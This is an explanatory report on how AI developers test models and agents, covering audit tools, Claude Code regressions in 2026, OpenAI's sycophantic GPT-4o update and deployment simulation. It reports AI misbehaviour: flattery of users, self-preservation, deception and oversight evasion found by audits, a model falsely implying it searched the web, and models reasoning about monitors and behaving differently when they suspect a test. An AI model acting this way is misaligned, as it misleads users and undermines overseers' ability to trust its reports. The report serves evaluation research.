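Anthropic applied 111 such instructions to 14 models and found cases of deception, evasion of oversight and help with harmful requests. It cautions that the overall scores are "rarely useful in absolute terms", because many of the instructions are not designed to provoke the behaviour in question. Comparisons between models are more informative.

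In the original version of Petri, the target was usually a bare model with invented tools, so a developer learned little about a particular agent. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and released a third version with an add-on called Dish, which runs the audit with the system prompt and harness the model would have in real use. The package's PyPI page, *Dish*, lists Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI among the agents it supports. Dish makes the agent under test more realistic, but the auditor still chooses the inputs.

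*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures one behaviour in depth. A model first studies a description of the behaviour, and the tool then generates scenarios that might provoke it. In each scenario, a model plays the user and the tools, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

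Bloom's elicitation rate depends on how the tool searches, so it should not be read as a failure rate in ordinary use. In a chart that Anthropic published with Bloom, Claude Opus 4.1 has an elicitation rate of 85% for self-preservation, and Claude Opus 4.5 has a rate of 10%. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not mean that 85% of Opus 4.1's users encountered the behaviour, because Bloom wrote the scenarios to provoke it and continued each conversation until it appeared or the turns ran out. The rate also depends on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 took that role, it hardly brought out one quirk that the researchers had planted in a model, although the other models they tried did so easily.

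Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some scenarios consistently produced the behaviour and others consistently did not, but those with middling scores varied from run to run. A search that finds the right scenario may therefore need to run it several times to expose the failure.

To estimate how often a failure found by a search will happen in real use, a team has to multiply how often the input occurs by how often the agent fails on it. Suppose a search finds that a refund agent fails 80% of the time when a customer pastes in an email that contains somebody else's order number. If one conversation in 10,000 includes such an email, an agent with 10,000 conversations a day will fail this way about 0.8 times a day. If one in 50 does, it will fail 160 times a day. The team can get the 80% from the search, but it needs data on real use to know how often customers paste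 in such emails.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) try to find rare behaviours and estimate their probability. They generate prompts from random numbers, keep those that produce the longest answers, and explore similar prompts for still longer ones. If about a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass the next of three length thresholds, the probability of an answer long enough to pass all three is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The method needs only the model's replies, and as few as 200 of them. The probability applies to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

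Jones and colleagues note that a search may find an input so contrived that no user will ever send it, or miss a common failure because it tried the wrong inputs. If a search finds nothing, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, regardless of the number of attempts, because the attempts were not a random sample of real use.

Frequency matters less when users are hostile. An attacker who finds an input that makes an agent reveal customer records can send it a thousand times, or publish it for others to use. An input that occurred in one conversation in a million may then quickly become common, so a team has good reason to fix the failure as soon as a search finds it.

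## Three changes to Claude Code that passed internal tests in 2026

In March and April 2026, Anthropic released three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, that made it worse for many users. One made the model do less work by default, one accidentally deleted its earlier reasoning, and one told it to write less. The changes affected the harness and its settings, not the models. Anthropic had tested all three far more thoroughly than a smoke test would. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, describes what went wrong and why the tests didn't prevent it.

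| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowers the default effort from high to medium |
| Early March | Anthropic starts looking into complaints about quality |
| 26 March | Anthropic releases the change that deletes reasoning |
| 2 April | Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, files a long complaint on GitHub |
| 6 April | Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defends medium effort |
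| 7 April | The default returns to high for some users |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the deletion bug, after more than a week spent finding the cause |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases the length limits together with Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 20 April | Anthropic removes the length limits after new tests show a drop |
| Week of 20 April | The default returns to high for the remaining users |
| 23 April | Anthropic publishes its explanation and resets subscribers' usage limits |

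Anthropic says that it reversed the effort change on 7 April and had resolved all three issues by 20 April, but its release notes show that some customers got the reversal later. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the 7 April change only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who reach the models through an API key or another company's cloud. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got the high default in the week of 20 April, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* lists that change in version 2.1.117, one version after the release that Anthropic says resolved all three issues. Max subscribers therefore had the lower default for about seven weeks, rather than the five that the 7 April date implies.

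### Lower effort by default

Effort is a setting users can change to control how much work Claude does on a request, including how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking in with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*).

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with effort set to high. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks, without the occasional very long pause. Anthropic called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" in its release notes, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces. The tests had detected the loss of intelligence, and Anthropic judged it acceptable,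 but decided a month later that this had been the wrong trade-off.

An average can make a loss look small when a few users bear most of it. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and the agent solves 95% of them at either setting, while its success rate on the remaining hard tasks falls from 60% to 40%. The overall rate falls from 91.5% to 89.5%, which seems acceptable for a much faster program. But a developer who uses the agent only for hard tasks gets a third fewer successes.

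Anthropic hasn't said how its March results varied with difficulty, but later figures for other models suggest that the effect can be this uneven. @IT's *AIへの「念のためプロンプト」はもう逆効果 Claudeのトークンを浪費する6つのアンチパターン* reports results that Anthropic published in September. On the 50 hardest tasks of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 30.9% at maximum effort, 19.4 points more than at low effort. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the last increase in effort raised Fable 5.1's score by only half a point, a gain within the normal variation between runs. The two comparisons cover different ranges of effort, so they show only that the benefit of more effort depends heavily on the task and the starting point.

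Lowering a model's effort level may not reduce its scores on easy tasks. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, gave one model a program with eight planted faults and a set of ten maths and counting problems. He ran each test three times at low, medium and high effort, and all 18 runs got full marks. The only difference he could find was time, with high effort taking about 50% longer than low effort on the program. At low effort, the model could already do every task small enough for him to mark exactly. A developer who compares effort levels with a smoke test has the same problem, because the test measures the time saved but can't detect the loss of any ability its tasks don't require.

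Users' effort settings were also a poor warning. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the effort level more visible, but most users stayed on medium. From that alone, a team could have concluded that users were satisfied, but many may never have touched the setting.

In Hacker News' *Issue*, a discussion of Laurenzo's complaint, several programmers said they hadn't noticed any decline. Some split their work into small, tightly specified steps or had the agent research and plan before it edited anything. Lower effort would probably harm that kind of work least, although a few self-selected comments can't confirm this.

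### Reasoning deleted on every turn

The deletion bug came from an attempt to reduce the processing needed to resume old conversations. The harness resends the whole conversation at every step, including the model's earlier reasoning, so Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, and reuse it if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. After a period of inactivity, the servers delete the copy, and the next request has to process everything. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Cherny described an extreme case in which someone returns after an hour to a 900,000-token conversation and a single message uses up a significant part of their allowance.

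Anthropic therefore decided to remove old reasoning from a session, one time only, after the session had been idle for more than an hour. The servers had to process the prompt again anyway, so a shorter prompt would save money.

Suppose a developer spends the morning using Claude Code to fix a login bug. The model finds that two servers use different time zones, leaves the database unchanged because an older program still reads from it, and edits three files. The developer then takes a 90-minute lunch break and continues in the same session.

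| Request | Intended behaviour | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First message after lunch | Remove the old reasoning | The same |
| Next message | Remove nothing more | Keep only the latest block of reasoning and remove the rest |
| Every later message | Remove nothing more | Keep only the latest block again |
| A message sent while the model is using a tool | Remove nothing more | Remove even reasoning from the work in progress |

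The edits and tool results stayed in the conversation, so by mid-afternoon it still showed the time-zone check added to one file, but not the reason for it. The model might therefore repeat the investigation or undo the check. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Each deletion also changed the earlier text of the prompt, so the cached copy no longer matched. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. If so, the change raised the cost of the rest of a resumed session, although it was meant to reduce the cost of resuming.

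The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't describe the tests in detail, but it is easy to see how the change could have passed them.

A unit test checks one piece of code. It might move the clock forward an hour, send one message and confirm that the old reasoning is gone. That test passes because the code handles the first message correctly. An end-to-end test runs the whole program, but it typically starts a new session and finishes within minutes, so the session never gets old enough for its reasoning to be removed.

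The bug was hard for reviewers to spot because it arose from how Claude Code's handling of context interacted with the API and the model's reasoning feature, so the code in any one place could look right. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew these changes contained a bug, and it doesn't say how often the same reviewer raises false alarms about sound code.

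Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for staff to notice, even though people do leave sessions open over lunch. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, staff failed to reproduce it even when they tested a version meant for customers.

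Old sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case", were common for some users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time prompting in them than in new ones. Willison is one heavy user, but the bug lasted as long as the session kept running, so a single lunch break was enough to affect the whole afternoon.

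A tester can check for this bug with scripted replies, like those Kohl and colleagues use, instead of a live model. The tester moves the clock forward an hour, sends three messages and counts the blocks of reasoning in the third prompt. It's important that the test continues after the first message.

### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic therefore added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

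Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations with ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

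It doesn't explain why the limit hurt. One plausible reason is that the agent uses the text between tool calls as notes. It can write down which files it has ruled out and reread that twenty steps later, but 25 words may be too few for such notes. Anthropic had added the line to prepare for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 received it as well.

In an ablation, a tester runs the tests with the full prompt, then removes one line, runs the same tests again and compares the results. The tester puts the line back and repeats this with the next one. If the success rate rises when a line is removed, that line was hurting performance.

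The result of removing a line depends on the other lines in the prompt. If two lines require short answers, removing either one alone may change nothing, and the tester may wrongly conclude that both are harmless. Anthropic says that the length limits hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing every pair would reveal such combinations, but a prompt of 100 lines has 4,950 pairs.

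Testing many lines also produces false alarms. If none of the 100 lines has any effect, testing each at the usual 5% significance level will still flag about five. Running many evaluations creates the same problem, so a drop on one evaluation could be due to chance. Chance is less likely here because the drop appeared on both models, but Anthropic gives no margin of error.

### How many trials a small drop takes

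Weeks of testing can miss a small drop simply because the number of trials is too low. Suppose the old prompt succeeds on 80% of trials and the new one on 77%. With independent trials, the number needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 from the requirement that the test should detect a real drop 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. Here, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 trials per version.

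| Trials per version | Chance of finding a significant drop when success falls from 80% to 77% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7% |
| 300 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,900 | about 80% |

A team that runs 300 trials of each version will therefore miss this drop about six times in seven. If both versions score exactly 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 points in either direction, so finding no regression shows only that any drop is probably smaller than 6 points.

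Fewer tasks are needed if both versions run the same ones, because the comparison then depends only on tasks where their results differ. If only the old prompt succeeds on 8% of tasks, only the new one succeeds on 5%, and they agree on the rest, about 1,100 tasks are enough. Running 100 tasks eleven times each is only a partial substitute, because it gives a more precise result for those 100 tasks, but the effect on other tasks may differ.

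These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic doesn't give the size of its suites or say whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the earlier score. A 3% relative drop from 80% would leave 77.6%, and detecting it would take about 4,500 trials per version. The original tests may also have missed the drop because they contained no tasks where a word limit matters. In that case, more trials wouldn't have helped, and only a broader set of tasks could have revealed it.

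Outsiders who wanted to check the complaints faced the same sample-size problem. One commenter in the April discussion pointed to an independent tracker of Claude Code that showed no problem. On Hacker News, the maker of a tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day conceded that its daily margins of error were "quite large" and that weekly totals were more sensitive. He put the cost at $100 to $150 a day at API prices. At 50 trials a day, collecting 2,900 for each version would take 58 days and cost roughly $6,000 to $9,000, but the length limits were in use for only four days.

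Small test suites remain common, including in Anthropic's own advice to developers. In one of the September demonstrations that @IT describes, an improved customer-support agent scored 90.5% on 14 new tickets, compared with 78.6% for the original. Those percentages are consistent with three runs of each ticket, or 42 trials per agent. Even if all the trials were independent, the 12-point gap would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

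### Complaints and the slow diagnosis

Anthropic says it had trouble distinguishing the early reports from normal variation in user feedback. The changes also overlapped and affected different people at different times, so complaints began on different dates and described different symptoms. Users had trouble interpreting their own experience, too. One Hacker News commenter found that he had used about twice as many expletives per message in the past week as in the three weeks before, and concluded that either the model had got worse or he had become less patient.

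Laurenzo's complaint, which VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates to 2 April, drew on much more data, covering 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing first. According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, cases in which it gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to around ten a day. That fits the effort change well, since effort affects how many files the model reads.

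But Laurenzo also dated part of the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Cherny replied that an update that month had hidden the model's reasoning from stored transcripts without reducing it, which would distort her analysis. He also said that from 9 February Opus 4.6 had set the length of its own reasoning. The three changes may not explain everything she saw, and some of it may come from the missing reasoning in her logs.

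Critics focused on how long Anthropic took to explain the problems. When Fortune (2026) asked about the complaints in mid-April, Anthropic declined to answer specific questions on the record. On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic had responded by pointing to a 6 March post in which Cherny explained how to change the effort setting. Anthropic had already fixed the deletion bug by the time this article appeared. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes users who felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but said that "a month to get this out is crummy".

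Some users suspected that Anthropic had lowered quality to save scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but says it never intentionally degrades its models. Its account doesn't show what the motive was, because the changes were all partly meant to save time or tokens, and saving tokens benefits both the user and the company.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. Kennedy's team measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and completion rates. That is far from Anthropic's 3%, but the two figures measure different things, and the 3% covers only the length limits. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and the much older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%. The rates are almost the same, so the tests are little help in judging what happened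 in March.

### Remedies and later evidence

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact version of Claude Code that customers use. It would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue the ablations, and restrict instructions written for one model to that model. It would also give its automated reviewer access to code from more repositories, and add soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence.

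During a soak period, a change runs in limited use before wider release so that slow or rare faults have time to appear. In a gradual rollout, the developer gives the change to a small share of users, checks the results and then increases the share. Both methods limit how many people encounter a fault, but they work only if someone can notice it.

More testing time alone would not have been enough in April. The length limits had already gone through weeks of internal testing, in effect a soak period, but without a measure that could show the loss. A few days of use would have been enough for the deletion bug if the people using the program had been able to trigger it. The promise about the public version is therefore important, although the change to how reasoning was displayed hid the bug even in that version.

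A gradual rollout can provide the trials that a prepared suite lacks. If users give an agent 10,000 tasks a day, a new version that handles 1% of the tasks will complete 2,900 trials in 29 days, and one that handles 10% will take about three days. But most of those trials have no known right answer, and users can react more favourably to the worse version. Anthropic was already releasing some features gradually. Its changelog for 16 April, the day the length limits went out to everyone, describes a new Windows tool as "progressively rolling out".

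One Reddit user claimed that the length limits remained in the system prompt after 20 April. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, and takes the fact that the user's workaround helped as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The evidence for both is weak because it comes from one person, and the workaround targeted five different failures at once, so the improvement doesn't show which instruction caused the trouble.

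There is little public evidence on whether the remedies worked. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in August in which Anthropic made its website and desktop app faster. Engineers put risky changes behind switches that could turn them off, and released the riskiest to employees first. Anthropic says none of the more than 3,000 changes caused a customer incident or had to be withdrawn. This shows the company can release carefully at high speed, but the product was different and speed is easier to measure. The team tracked it by counting processor instructions, a number that hardly varies between runs, and automatically rejected any change that raised the count. No comparable count exists for how well an agent repairs software.

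Code review has since become more important. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The automated reviewer spends most of its effort on existing code, where it would have to look to find something like the deletion bug. The number of review rounds doesn't show how many such bugs the reviewer finds.

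In version 2.1.117, Anthropic also changed the command for resuming a conversation so that it offers to summarise a large, old session before the model rereads it. Summarising can lose reasoning too, but the user now chooses whether to do it.

The effort default has since gone back to medium for one new model. Opus 4.8 launched in May with high effort as its default (Anthropic, 2026), but Opus 5.5 has defaulted to medium since its launch in September. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Anthropic chose medium because the new model at that level matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort on coding and knowledge work. That is a better justification than the one in March, when the same model did less at the lower setting. But the result is across many tasks, and Anthropic advises developers to try several effort levels on their own tasks.

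## Testing on real traffic: two cases from OpenAI

In April 2025, users' reactions led OpenAI to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that was worse than the version it replaced. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. GPT-4o was a chat model rather than an agent, and the update changed the model rather than its prompt, but a team might run the same kinds of tests on an agent. OpenAI has since developed another way to use real traffic, in which a new model answers old conversations before anyone uses it.

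### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

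The update had gone through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness on prepared data | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly the harm a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how much people used ChatGPT | Users liked the new version |
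| Hand checks by expert testers | How the model's replies felt in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

None of the first three measured flattery. A maths test gives a correct answer full marks with or without a compliment, and a safety test built around malicious users is weak evidence of how the model treats well-meaning ones. The flattery probably did affect the A/B test results, but it showed up as an improvement.

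Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how this happened in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI made many candidate versions and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it the next day. If people like flattery, this kind of test tends to select the most flattering candidate.

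The training had the same weakness. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training, and then used such ratings to judge the result. An A/B test on those ratings can show whether the model has learned to please users, but not whether pleasing them was the right goal. The trouble may also have come from a combination of changes, as with the length limits in Claude Code. OpenAI says that several changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

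Ratings also come too early to show some kinds of harm. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Average ratings also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to move the average even if the new version harmed them badly.

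### Why the hand checks did better

The expert testers read whole replies and had no fixed list of faults to score. They also knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's account of how its models should behave, which discourages flattery. They could therefore object to something that users enjoyed and no test measured.

It is unclear how specific their objection was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team had already identified sycophancy as a problem, OpenAI could have tested for it before release, for instance by having a grader count unearned praise in a few hundred replies from each version. Anthropic built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

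OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users. Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake, since OpenAI had let automated tests and A/B results override the hand checks. But one case can't show that hand checks are generally more reliable, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. A more modest lesson is that when an experienced tester dislikes a version and can't say why, it is worth spending a day to find out.

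The rollback did not fully solve the problem, because the late-March version it restored was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic. A team that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a fault that both share, or one that grows a little with every release.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for volunteers and added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that the sycophancy score on prepared conversations had fallen 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying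 users.

The offline and live results agree well, and they suggest that the problem in April was what OpenAI measured, not A/B testing itself. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the reward and the final results, part of the improvement may come from GPT-5 fitting that grader's criteria for sycophancy.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

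An A/B test exposes users to a new version before its developer knows how it behaves. Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, puts the new model into real conversations without real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the old model's reply and everything after it.
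2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

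Suppose a user spends six messages planning a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asks how much a 14% tax adds to a hotel bill. GPT-5.4 receives the conversation, including GPT-5.2's earlier answers, and writes a reply to the tax question that the user never sees.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, API developers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate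 or help with violent crime, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as false claims about tools.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates in real traffic, per 100,000 replies, as Williams and colleagues report them.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
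|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The most impressive forecast was for lying about tools, because the rate tripled and the simulation predicted it almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, including those the researchers made in retrospect for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

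OpenAI's usual test sets for harmful content, called Challenging Prompts, consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a category of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the test sets in 7. Three of the test sets' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it could not predict a change. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the test sets in 16.

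A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and OpenAI argues that these matter most for a decision about release. However, nobody knows before the release which categories those will be. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted that the rate would halve, but it rose by a fifth.

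The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but the researchers made some of them after the model's release. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the launch, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later corrected errors in the figures for both comparison methods. The corrected results still favour the simulation over Challenging Prompts, though Williams and colleagues say the comparison no longer counts as a confirmatory test.

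To find out why some forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and the traffic were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Such differences explained most of the largest errors, including the one for browser use. The researchers suspect the cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. Without the differences caused by the simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

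### A new failure in GPT-5.1

The last row of the table covers what OpenAI calls calculator hacking. When GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, it sometimes opened its browser tool, used it to do a sum, and behaved as if it had searched the web. This is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT's traffic during the period. When they later had GPT-5.1 answer conversations from before its release, their automated audit found the behaviour. The old conversations only needed to contain the sort of question that led the new model to do it, not examples of calculator hacking itself.

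This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about the behaviour, and it was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they audited real traffic and found nothing new. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000, provided the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times. Finding calculator hacking is the main evidence that the audit can detect behaviours this rare.

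A simulation might have revealed the flattery in GPT-4o's replies before any user saw them, but the researchers would still have had to recognize it as a fault, or the audit would have had to flag it as one. None of the 20 categories covers ordinary flattery. The closest ones concern emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions.

### Whether the model recognises a test

If a model believes it is being tested, it may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this belief evaluation awareness, whether or not it is correct. A prompt such as "Create hello.txt", which *ADK Arena* used in a smoke test, gives little sign that anyone needs the file.

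Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations with simulated ones and with conventional tests, including SWE-bench, maths problems and scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or deceive. One of their measures was metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario. A model is metagaming if, for instance, it follows a ban on using code because it thinks a monitor might catch a violation.

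| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the transcript afterwards, classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first row shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted while working. Models often recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". About one in 20 real conversations also looked like a test, often because the user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

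The other two rows are closer to what a tester needs to know, and their rates vary widely between tests. On maths problems, metagaming appeared in only 1.5% of the model's reasoning, and a correct proof is correct whatever the model thinks it is for. In scenarios that tempt the model to cheat, metagaming appeared in 76%, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour with users. The simulation avoids most of this problem, at least in ordinary chats. But the averages for those chats cover mostly harmless conversations, so they don't show how often the model suspects a test in the few where it could do real damage.

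### Agents whose tools change things

Replaying works less well for agents because their tools depend on things outside the conversation. Suppose the old agent renamed a file and then ran a program that uses it. If the new agent edits the file instead of renaming it, the program's recorded output no longer applies. A single run can contain hundreds of tool calls like this. Rebuilding every file, database and web service as it was is often impractical. Giving an untested agent access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

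Williams and colleagues therefore had another model write the results that the tools would have returned. This is the reverse of the tests by Kohl and colleagues, which use scripted replies in place of the model. The simulator had four aids:

- the recorded session, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands that needed no outside access
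- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

The test used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex. To measure realism, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The result is more impressive because the real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the judge could also have used differences between the two models to tell the endings apart.

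This finding applies to one judge and to sessions for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. A stronger judge, or a person who knows the project, might notice more. A simulated result can also be realistic but wrong, for example if the simulator reports that a program passed tests it would have failed. The transcript then looks normal, but the agent never has to deal with the failure. The recorded session also becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old agent's.

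The simulation's rates of misbehaviour therefore matter too, and they were roughly right. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 worked through its own past sessions with simulated tools, the rates were "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones. Before GPT-5.5 was released, the same method predicted that it would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

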